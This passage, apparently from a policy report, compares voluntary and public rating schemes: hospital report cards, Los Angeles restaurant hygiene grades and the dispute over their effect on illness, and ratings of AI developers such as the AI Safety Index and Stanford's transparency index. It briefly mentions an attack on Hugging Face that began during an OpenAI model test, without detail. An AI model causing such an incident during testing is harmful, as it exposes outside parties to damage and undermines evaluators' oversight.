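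The hospitals do not seem to have responded out of fear of losing patients. Hospital leaders expected the report to affect their public image but not their share of patients, and they were right. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays among people insured through the Alliance's employers and found no shift away from the poorly rated hospitals in the year after publication. Few people who had come across the report used it to choose or recommend a hospital, but almost half talked about it with someone over the next two years. Shortly after publication, 63% of those who had come across it could name a poorly rated hospital, compared with 40% of people surveyed beforehand.

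Reputation may have mattered more in Madison than elsewhere because changing hospitals there was unusually difficult. More than 85% of local doctors belonged to groups tied to a particular hospital, so patients who switched would usually have had to find a new doctor. In New York, highly rated hospitals and surgeons did gain market share, according to a study by Mukamel and Mushlin that Dranove and colleagues cite. A bad reputation can also cost a hospital donations, even if it keeps its patients. Hospitals in the Alliance's area raised an average of $250,000 a year from donors.

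The evidence that publicity changed effort is stronger than the evidence that it improved results. The researchers could not assign hospitals to the public report at random, and the 24 hospitals in it may have cared more about quality because they already dealt with the Alliance. Hospitals also described their own efforts and may have exaggerated them. Across all the hospitals, maternity scores in the public and private groups improved by about the same amount, after allowing for hospital size. The publicly rated hospitals improved more only when the researchers left out one large regional hospital that had got worse, and this is weak evidence because they excluded it after seeing its result.

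The study also does not show that confidential grades are useless. In Wisconsin, a private report went only to the hospital concerned, whereas rival chief executives see nuclear operators' confidential grades and have their own reasons to care.

### Los Angeles puts grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county had voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results, and the first grade cards appeared in January 1998. Inspectors start from 100 points and deduct a fixed number for each fault, such as three for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scores below 70 gets a card showing its numerical score.

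Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that compulsory display of grade cards raised restaurants' scores by 4.4 points on average, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. In cities in the county that let restaurants decide whether to show their cards, scores rose by about 3.3 points. Owners there may have been preparing for compulsory display, which most cities soon adopted.

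Customers also responded to the grades. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Diners may react more strongly than hospital patients because they see the grade at the door and can easily eat elsewhere.

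Jin and Leslie estimated that restaurant grade cards in Los Angeles cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%, which made the city the standard example of successful disclosure. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that later researchers identified.

### Why the fall in illness disappeared

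Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader had planned to use hospital admissions to measure the effect of a grading scheme in Seattle, but admissions varied too much to detect even a 20% change. They therefore went back to Los Angeles for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed cases of illness, which are far more numerous than admissions.

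The longer record showed a huge salmonella outbreak across Southern California that peaked around 1994. Investigators traced much of it to eggs from one large ranch, and egg producers tightened their safety practices in response. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, so they included the decline but not the outbreak before it. Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, had almost the same decline.

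| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, in which researchers look for an effect where there should be none. They applied the original method to the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced grade cards in 1998, and found an effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

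They also found a problem in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and, at the same time, food-borne illnesses with other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, that clean kitchens should not affect. This requires a separate estimate of the change in each type of illness in each place. The original model allowed the two types of illness to follow different trends in Los Angeles but allowed only one shared trend elsewhere.

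That assumption was badly wrong for Southern California. On the logarithmic scale that both teams used, where −0.19 is a fall of about 17%, food-borne admissions changed by −0.19 in both Los Angeles and the rest of the region. Other digestive admissions changed by +0.08 in Los Angeles and +0.09 in the rest of the region. The full comparison is

[−0.19 − (−0.19)] − [0.08 − 0.09] = +0.01,

or practically nothing. The original model replaces both of the region's figures with their average, −0.05:

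[−0.19 − (−0.05)] − [0.08 − (−0.05)] = −0.27,

which looks like a fall of about 24%. The −0.05 appears in both brackets and cancels out, so this estimate depends only on what happened in Los Angeles. Changing the comparison region could not have exposed the error.

The corrected model still showed a fall of about 18% where display was compulsory, with the rest of California as the comparison. The effect vanished when Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with Southern California, which had been through the same outbreak. When they kept the statewide comparison but also counted campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out, the fall was about 10% and no longer statistically significant. Including campylobacter made the result depend less on salmonella.

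Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their original conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, a published reply with the same main title. They still find a pronounced fall compared with central and northern California, but agree that it is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. The two teams disagree mainly about which comparison is right. The rest of Southern California seems the better choice because it shared the outbreak, unless the cards also led restaurants in nearby counties to clean up. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them. Spillovers also could not explain why salmonella was already falling before 1998.

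The cards may still have affected health. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledged that the better methods could miss a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most admissions. Their estimate of the effect of compulsory display, compared with Southern California, is zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. The cards could therefore have prevented one in ten food-borne admissions without a clear effect showing in the data.

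### Inspectors who round up

The dispute also makes it harder to tell how much of the 4.4-point rise in hygiene scores came from cleaner kitchens. Jin and Leslie knew that inspectors might have become more generous, and they used the fall in illness as evidence that kitchens had become cleaner.

Some of the rise in scores clearly did not come from better hygiene. Before the grade cards, inspection scores formed a smooth curve. Afterwards they bunched at 90, the lowest score that earns an A, with a smaller cluster at 80. Jin and Leslie think it much more likely that inspectors ignored a fault when a restaurant was a point or two short than that restaurants aimed for 90 and stopped there, since few could control their scores so precisely. Inspectors deduct two points for a dirty but working toilet, which is enough to turn an A into a B. For a restaurant with average revenue of about $260,000,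 the difference between the two grades was worth roughly $13,000 a year.

The auditors in Gujarat also reported suspiciously many readings just within a limit, but the factories were paying them, whereas Los Angeles's inspectors worked for the county. Jin and Leslie suggest that the inspectors may have felt bad about making a restaurant lose customers, like a teacher who raises a mark of 89 to 90. Paying graders independently removes one reason for leniency, but they may still be lenient when a low grade has serious consequences.

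Other cities have had similar trouble. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Daniel Ho's research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Customers learn little from a grade if nearly every restaurant gets an A or if the grade depends on which inspector visited.

A warning reserved for the worst restaurants may be more useful. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst ones reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one, which suggests they fixed what the inspectors were checking but doesn't show that fewer customers fell ill.

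### Effort is easier to change than harm

The wider research on health care shows the same difference between effort and results. Nearly a dozen studies have examined whether public reporting prompts hospitals to work on quality, and they find fairly consistently that it does, according to an overview in The Hospitalist. Hospitals tend to concentrate this work on what the report measures. In Wisconsin, the hospitals in the public report did no more than others to improve care in general, but did more in maternity and heart care. Groups of doctors in the state also improved on many published measures, including cholesterol control and breast cancer screening, according to the Commonwealth Fund. The groups told researchers that they could act on only some of the measures and had to set priorities.

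The evidence that public reporting makes patients healthier is much weaker. In 2018 Metcalfe and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of public reporting for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They concluded that it may slightly improve some patients' outcomes but may make little or no difference to where people seek care. They rated the certainty of both findings as low, meaning that further research could well change them, and judged the evidence inadequate to guide policy. They found no evidence on adverse effects, so they could not say how often published grades lead doctors to turn away the patients who most need treatment.

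## Public ratings of AI developers

The groups that grade AI developers mostly assess what companies publish about their own precautions, because they have no count of harm comparable to the patient deaths that New York could use to grade its heart surgeons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also campaigns for AI regulation, produces the best-known rating, the AI Safety Index. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on transparency, and SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores their safety frameworks.

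### How the AI Safety Index works

The latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders test them too.
- **Current harms** (9): how its models score on safety benchmarks, how it protects users' privacy and responds to serious incidents, and what it does for the military.
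- **Safety frameworks** (4): how well its published policy identifies risks, sets thresholds, plans safeguards and assigns responsibility.
- **Existential safety** (4): its plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** (4): its legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** (10): what it discloses about its models and incidents, which voluntary schemes it has joined, and its stance on regulation.

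The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from company documents, research papers, benchmarks and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts, most of them professors, then read the evidence. Each graded only the domains they knew well, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

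| | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
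| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The reviewers also criticized the highest-scoring companies. No company had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do harm, on its flagship model in the index. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. In existential safety, the reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the top three companies, which scored better than the rest mainly because of their research and support for outside researchers.

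Small differences in the scores mean little. A company seems to receive a letter grade only when its score reaches that grade's value, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. If five experts grade a domain and one of them raises OpenAI from a C to a C+, the domain average rises by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01. Two such changes would have given OpenAI the higher grade. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are effectively tied, with scores only 0.01 apart.

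### Four editions

The institute has published four editions since late 2024.

| | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | D− | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | | F | D | F |
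| Mistral | | | | F |
| Number of indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

The early grades are hard to compare with the later ones because the institute substantially changed the indicators after the first edition. The last two editions are more comparable because they share 35 indicators. The latest edition added two, on serious incidents and military work, and both gave reviewers new reasons to lower grades. The panel also gained a member, and reviewers may expect more of companies as models become more dangerous. A lower grade can therefore mean that a company did worse or that the reviewers became stricter.

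xAI's fall has more specific causes. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images of real people, including children. The company had answered the institute's survey for the December edition but not for the July one.

No winter 2026 edition had appeared by 2 December, when the home page of the Future of Life Institute still listed the summer one.

### Stanford's transparency index

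The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers companies that make large general-purpose models on which others build products. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and with what effects.

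A company generally earns a point for disclosing something, whether or not the information is reassuring. For example, the researchers check whether a company describes how it protects its models from theft, but do not judge whether the protection would work.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that neither company disclosed anything about its training data, its models' risks or its steps to reduce them. Six companies have received scores in all three editions of the index.

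| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The drop in 2025 overstates the decline in openness because the researchers rewrote the indicators that year and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, made several of them harder to satisfy. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ operations and at least 570,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A year later it disclosed neither figure for its new model.

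### Scores for safety frameworks

SaferAI grades only developers' safety frameworks, using the same four headings as the safety framework section of the AI Safety Index. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. It has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

Four of its researchers, Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, applied a more detailed version of the method to 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries, and the companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, so even the highest scorers could improve a lot by adopting each other's practices. Nearly half the available points were for things that no company had promised. Most frameworks did not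 give a number for how much risk the company would accept, or state how capable a model would have to be before the company paused development.

One person can also run a rating. Zach Stein-Perlman built two websites that assess developers' safety work and their claims about it, but both were last updated in September 2025.

A newer approach grades models by their behaviour. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on one such project, which found large differences in how leading models act as autonomous agents. Models that anyone can download did worst. Testing behaviour is closer to a crash test than to a review of company documents, but it doesn't cover how a company guards its models or what its managers would do in an emergency.

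### Do the rankings agree?

The table compares five companies across these ratings and Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments, which xAI did not sign.

| | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | White House commitments, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | 35% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 | 33% | 83% |
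| Google | 2.01 | 41 | 20% | 77% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 | 22% | 67% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 | 18% | |

Anthropic ranks first or second in every rating, and xAI ranks last in every rating that includes it. Eight companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the transparency index. The correlation between their rankings in the two indexes is 0.79 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship), which is fairly close agreement for two groups of graders using different methods.

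However, the ratings share much of their evidence. All of them rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that writes a lot about safety tends to score well on each. The institute also used SaferAI's framework indicators and some of its evidence, although its own reviewers set the grades. Agreement between the ratings is therefore stronger evidence that they measure documentation consistently than that the top-rated companies are the safest.

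The ratings differ mostly because each group counts different things. DeepSeek scored 32 for transparency, slightly above Meta, but received an F for safety. It releases its models and explains how it built them, which earns points from Stanford, but it has published no safety framework. Google scores higher than OpenAI on transparency but lower on safety, partly because the safety reviewers thought OpenAI tested for a broader range of risks.

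IBM is the most extreme case. It scored 95 for transparency, but Wang and colleagues found evidence for only 53% of their White House indicators. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade IBM because its models are not among the most capable. A company without such models may also find it easier to be open, because rivals have less to learn from its disclosures.

### What companies disclosed

The best evidence that a rating changed companies' behaviour comes from the transparency index's second round. In 2023 the Stanford researchers scored companies on information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports for the index, and 14 agreed. On average, each company published new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, which accounts for much of that year's rise in scores. Several companies revealed how much computing power they had used. Others gained points by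 stating that they had not used human workers to create training data. The index almost certainly caused these disclosures, because the companies made them in reports written for it.

The effect faded quickly. Only seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025. The researchers contacted more companies that year, so the share that agreed fell even more sharply, from 74% to 30%. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the seven as IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. They averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the six companies whose reports the researchers wrote. The companies that agreed may have had more to disclose, but the gap also suggests that answering the researchers' questions raises a company's score.

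Anthropic was one of the six, although it had written its own report the year before. It still scored highest for transparency among the five Frontier Model Forum members that the researchers assessed, all of which finished in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. If so, a published ranking may keep companies from scoring very low but give the better ones little reason to improve.

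The AI Safety Index has also made new facts public. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident, though California law requires it to report critical ones. It also disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. Participation in the survey has held steady. Five companies answered it for the December 2025 edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), and five did in 2026, with Meta in place of xAI.

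### Did practice change?

Companies have adopted some policies that the institute recommended. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index with a fully published whistleblowing policy, and by June 2026 Anthropic had one too. But whistleblower advocates had also been asking companies to publish these policies, and California had passed a law protecting AI workers who report serious dangers. The index may have contributed, but we can't tell from the timing how much was due to the index rather than the advocates or the law.

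The law also likely explains the safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, five companies published or updated fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. Meta's improvement from an F to a D+ may have another cause, as reviewers noticed that its attitude to severe risks changed after it reorganised its leadership in 2025.

Several recommendations had no visible effect. Reviewers complained again in 2026 that companies rarely state their thresholds as numbers. Four of the leading companies weakened their promises to pause while the institute was grading them. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the company kept its C+. The grade is an average over six domains, which can easily hide a change of this kind.

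Ratings may influence AI developers more through legislation than through embarrassment, because a law based on a university's questions is much harder for a company to ignore than the questions themselves. According to Wan and colleagues, policymakers drew on the 2023 transparency index when they wrote the EU's disclosure rules for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress.

### Do better-graded companies cause less harm?

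Nobody has shown that public ratings of AI developers predict which companies will cause harm. Lie and Tingvall could compare hundreds of car crashes with the star ratings of the models involved. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, and the disasters that most worry its reviewers have not happened. Past harm also affects the grades, so a correlation between poor grades and past incidents would not show that the grades predict harm. A fair test would compare grades with incidents that happened afterwards.

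The Hugging Face attack, which began during an OpenAI test, is one such incident. It came a few weeks after the institute finished collecting the evidence that led reviewers to name OpenAI the leader in risk assessment. The grade mostly concerned whether OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities, so the attack doesn't refute it, and a company that runs more tests has more chances for one to go wrong. The reviewers had also warned that companies paid too little attention to risks from models used internally. But the top grade would have misled anyone who took it to mean that OpenAI ran its tests safely.

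### Who acts on the grades?

Researchers do not seem to have studied whether customers, staff, investors or insurers respond to these grades. There is no AI equivalent of Jin and Leslie's data on restaurant revenue.

In the transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points, while the other nine averaged 29. This may be because business customers ask harder questions before they buy, and a company that has already prepared the answers can publish them with little extra work. If so, some buyers care about disclosure, but they could learn what they need without looking at the index.

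The evidence about staff is also indirect. Amodei's account of recruits who chose Anthropic was about particular safety practices, not published grades. Investors and insurers could use a grade as a quick first check, but an insurer covering an AI agent would probably learn more from testing the agent.

### Objections to the ratings

Mistral rejected its last-place ranking, telling the news agency AFP that the institute's criteria did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for some indicators, because Mistral releases many of its models for anyone to download, and a developer cannot stop people from retraining a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework. Mistral promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish one and, like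 Z.ai, still had not done so two years later.

Critics can also object that the Future of Life Institute is campaigning on the issue it grades. When it announced the December 2025 results, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants", as Cumming reported. Two months later the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Some reviewers are outspoken too. On the index's web page, David Krueger called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

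Two of the ten information-sharing indicators illustrate the conflict. One gives credit for answering the institute's own survey, and the other for endorsing a statement the institute promoted, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. If all ten indicators counted equally, full marks on one instead of none would add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score. That is more than Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud, and Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement. No leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it, yet those companies still ranked highest. The institute also publishes the evidence behind its grades and, unlike credit rating agencies, does not depend on fees from the companies it grades.

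The size of the panel is a more serious problem. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed or whether a C is the average of a B and a D. The researchers who scored the White House commitments disagreed at first even on many yes-or-no questions, and experts who choose their own weights probably disagree more. The Stanford researchers reduce disagreement by defining each of their 100 indicators in advance, which is possible only because disclosure is easier to define than safety.

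Grades based on documents can also favour companies that are good at writing them. Chinese developers have less reason to write voluntary policies because the government already requires many of them to assess their services and report certain misuse. DeepSeek has these duties but received a D− for information sharing. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese law to reduce this bias. Rewarding documents is still defensible, because staff and journalists can hold a company to a published threshold. But a company can write a better policy without changing how it works, much as some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that the testers hit.

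The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are truthful. It doesn't try to grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they disclose so little about it. A company with excellent security can therefore receive the same grade as one with terrible security, though outsiders with access to the companies' internal work could tell them apart. METR and the other evaluators that OpenAI is admitting will have some of that access, but their work can improve public ratings only if OpenAI lets them publish unfavourable findings.

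## What separates the schemes that worked from those that did not

A scheme may succeed or fail for reasons largely unrelated to its rules, such as the price of insurance or the number of competitors. Researchers have therefore pooled evaluations of many voluntary programmes to look for common patterns. Nearly all of these programmes are environmental, partly because factory emissions are fairly easy to measure and compare.

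### What the pooled studies found

*The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, by the economists Morgenstern and Pizer, examined seven prominent programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. It concluded that joining probably cut a member's pollution by no more than 5%. Individual results ranged from zero to 28%, according to Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*. Researchers dispute the highest figure, which came from 33/50, an American programme of the 1990s that asked firms to release less of 17 toxic chemicals. An international treaty was already phasing out two of those chemicals, and a later study that excluded them found that joining led to higher emissions.

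Other reviews are no more favourable to voluntary programmes. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) describes them as at best a modest supplement to regulation. *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies* (Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, 2020) finds that voluntary pressure alone is unlikely to improve firms' environmental results significantly, whereas compulsory rules typically do.

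Even these findings may be too favourable, because *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* argues that poor data and self-selection have led people to overstate what such programmes achieve. Researchers have also studied only a small share of them. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) pooled 103 studies of just 23 programmes. Coglianese and Nash estimate that there are up to 200 government programmes in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union.

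A programme's total effect also depends on how many firms join. *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) treats this effect as roughly the number of members multiplied by the average improvement per member. Performance Track, an American programme that rewarded factories for going beyond the law, had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible sites. If there were 200,000 similar sites and every member cut its pollution by 28%, total pollution would fall by only 0.08%. Britain's climate agreements of 2001, introduced alongside an energy tax, covered almost 44% of industrial emissions, so a 5% cut by their members would lower total industrial emissions by about 2%.

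Financial incentives mostly helped by attracting more members, and did little to increase how much each one improved. A broad scheme with a small effect on each member can therefore cut pollution more than an exclusive scheme with a large effect on each. This doesn't hold for DNA synthesis, where an attacker needs only one careless supplier.

### Auditors and regulators

Outside certification seems to help in some programmes but not in others. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, which covers thousands of American factories, found that the environmental standard ISO 14001 attracted cleaner companies and then improved them further. Earlier evaluations of programmes without independent checks were much less favourable. Darnall and Sides pooled such evaluations in 2008 and found the worst results where members monitored themselves.

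However, the gains from certification are small. Coglianese and Nash note that in Potoski and Prakash's data, certified factories broke the law for only a week less on average than other factories. The evidence for "sustainable" labels on goods and services is also mixed. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* identified 37 relevant studies. Fourteen used credible methods, and only six of those found a benefit.

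*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) uses data from 1993 to 2003 to examine which American factories subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Factories were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Self-policing did least for the firms that most needed to change, because factories with a history of breaking the law were significantly less likely to keep their promises.

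Factories also kept their promises better when they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. This seems to contradict Coglianese and Nash, who found that voluntary programmes work best under the threat of compulsory rules, but the two findings may concern different kinds of threat. Firms have a reason to show that they can behave well when their whole industry faces regulation, but a firm that regulators have already threatened may promise whatever it takes to satisfy them.

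### The cases side by side

In the table, "practice" means what firms or graders did differently, and "harm" means deaths, pollution, losses and the like.

| Scheme | Who wrote the rules | Who checks | Results public? | Penalty for failure | Can a firm leave? | Legal backstop | Evidence on practice | Evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Trade association | Firms; hired auditors from 2005 | Mostly not | Expulsion, unused in its early years | Yes | Pollution and safety law | Mostly firms' own reports | Probably fewer accidents; no faster cuts in emissions |
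| INPO (nuclear) | Utilities jointly | Peer inspectors | No, but rival chief executives see grades | Peer pressure, trouble with insurance | Only with difficulty | NRC can close a plant | Much more reliable plants | Fewer dangerous events; INPO's share unknown |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Oil lobby group | Hired auditors | Combined figures only | Little | Yes | Federal rules, tightened after 2010 | Unknown | Unknown |
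| CAST (airlines) | Industry and regulator together | Members, using shared data | Combined figures only | Closer attention from the FAA | Yes | FAA rules | Airlines adopted specific fixes | Fatal accident risk fell by 83%; CAST's share unknown |
| FINRA (brokers) | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA's examiners | Yes, by broker | Fines, bans, expulsion | Only by giving up the business | SEC and courts | Half of offenders left their firm within a year | Many repeat offenders |
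| Credit ratings before 2008 | Rating agencies | Agencies that issuers paid | Yes | Bond sells for less | Issuers could pick another agency | Weak | Grades rose when issuers paid | 83% of Moody's 2006 AAA mortgage securities later downgraded |
| IGSC (DNA synthesis) | Member companies | One test, on joining | No | Exclusion | Yes | US funding rule, in full force from October 2027 | 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised orders | No known attack, which proves little |
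| Cyber Essentials | UK government | Outside assessors | Certificate only | Loss of certificate and some contracts | Yes | Data-protection law | Controls address most common flaws | 92% fewer insurance claims, but members differ |
| PCI DSS (card payments) | Card companies | Assessors, or the firm itself | Mostly not | Charges after a theft | Only by refusing cards | Mainly contracts | 43% fully compliant between reviews in 2020 | Unknown |
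| Crash ratings | Testers | The same testers | Yes, by model | Bad publicity, lost sales | No | Vehicle safety law | Carmakers redesigned cars, some only on the tested side | Far fewer driver deaths in well-rated cars |
| Braking pledge | Insurers' institute, regulator and carmakers | Carmakers, with some outside checks | Yes, by company | Bad publicity | Yes | Threat of a federal rule | All 20 met the main target | Brakes halve rear-end crashes; pledge's share unknown |
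| Heart surgery report cards | State governments | The states, from hospital records | Yes | Damaged reputation | No | State health regulators | Surgeons favoured healthier patients | Sicker patients did worse |
| Restaurant grades | County | County inspectors | Yes | Lost customers | No | County can close a kitchen | Scores rose, partly through rounding up | No clear fall in illness |
| AI pledges | Companies, some with the White House | Mostly the companies | In part | None of their own | Yes | EU law and a few state laws | 53% of 2023 indicators met; pause promises weakened | Unknown |
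| AI ratings | Non-profits and universities | The raters, mostly from documents | Yes | Damaged reputation | No | None | More disclosure in 2024, then less | Unknown |

### Where the pattern breaks

The most convincing successes tend to share two features. Someone outside the firm checks a specific result, such as a crash dummy's readings or a crew's performance in a simulator, and a firm that does badly suffers a loss it cannot undo by leaving the scheme.

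But there are exceptions in both directions. Early Responsible Care had neither feature and still probably reduced accidents. The braking pledge had no formal penalty, yet every carmaker met the main target. In both cases the firms had other reasons to act, because accidents cost chemical companies money and automatic brakes helped carmakers win safety awards. FINRA has nearly every power a self-regulator could have, but most advisers who commit misconduct are still in the industry a year later. New York's health department had no financial ties to the surgeons it graded, but its grades still gave them a reason to refuse the sickest patients.

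Publishing ratings does not explain why some schemes worked and others failed. INPO keeps its nuclear plant grades secret and crash testers publish theirs, and both schemes worked. Credit rating agencies also published their grades, but those were inflated. Giving ratings legal force can even do harm. Issuers shopped for generous credit ratings largely because regulators had made high ones so valuable.

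Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, conclude that no single design works everywhere. They cite an Indian project that rated pulp and paper mills and improved the largest and dirtiest ones, but not the cleanest. This seems to contradict Short and Toffel's finding that the worst offenders were the least likely to change. But a rating doesn't depend on a promise from the firm, so it may influence companies that would have broken one.

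Thirteen older schemes are also too few to show which feature matters most. Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations have no example in the table. Near-universal membership probably made INPO and CAST stronger, but it also made their effects harder to measure, because it left nobody to compare their members with. If researchers could test INPO as strictly as they tested Responsible Care, its record might look less impressive too.

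### AI by the same measures

AI companies' pledges most resemble early Responsible Care, at least until the auditors due under the White House accord start work. One difference is that outside groups already publish grades for each AI developer.

Potoski and Prakash warn that a scheme's sponsors can earn a reputation for strict rules and then quietly weaken the rules, because reputations are slow to change. A scheme can guard against this by requiring a supermajority for changes or giving outsiders a say. But an AI developer can usually rewrite its safety framework alone, as happened with the weakened promises to pause.

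Legal backing for AI safety standards is growing but varies by jurisdiction, and it is strongest in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024). Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

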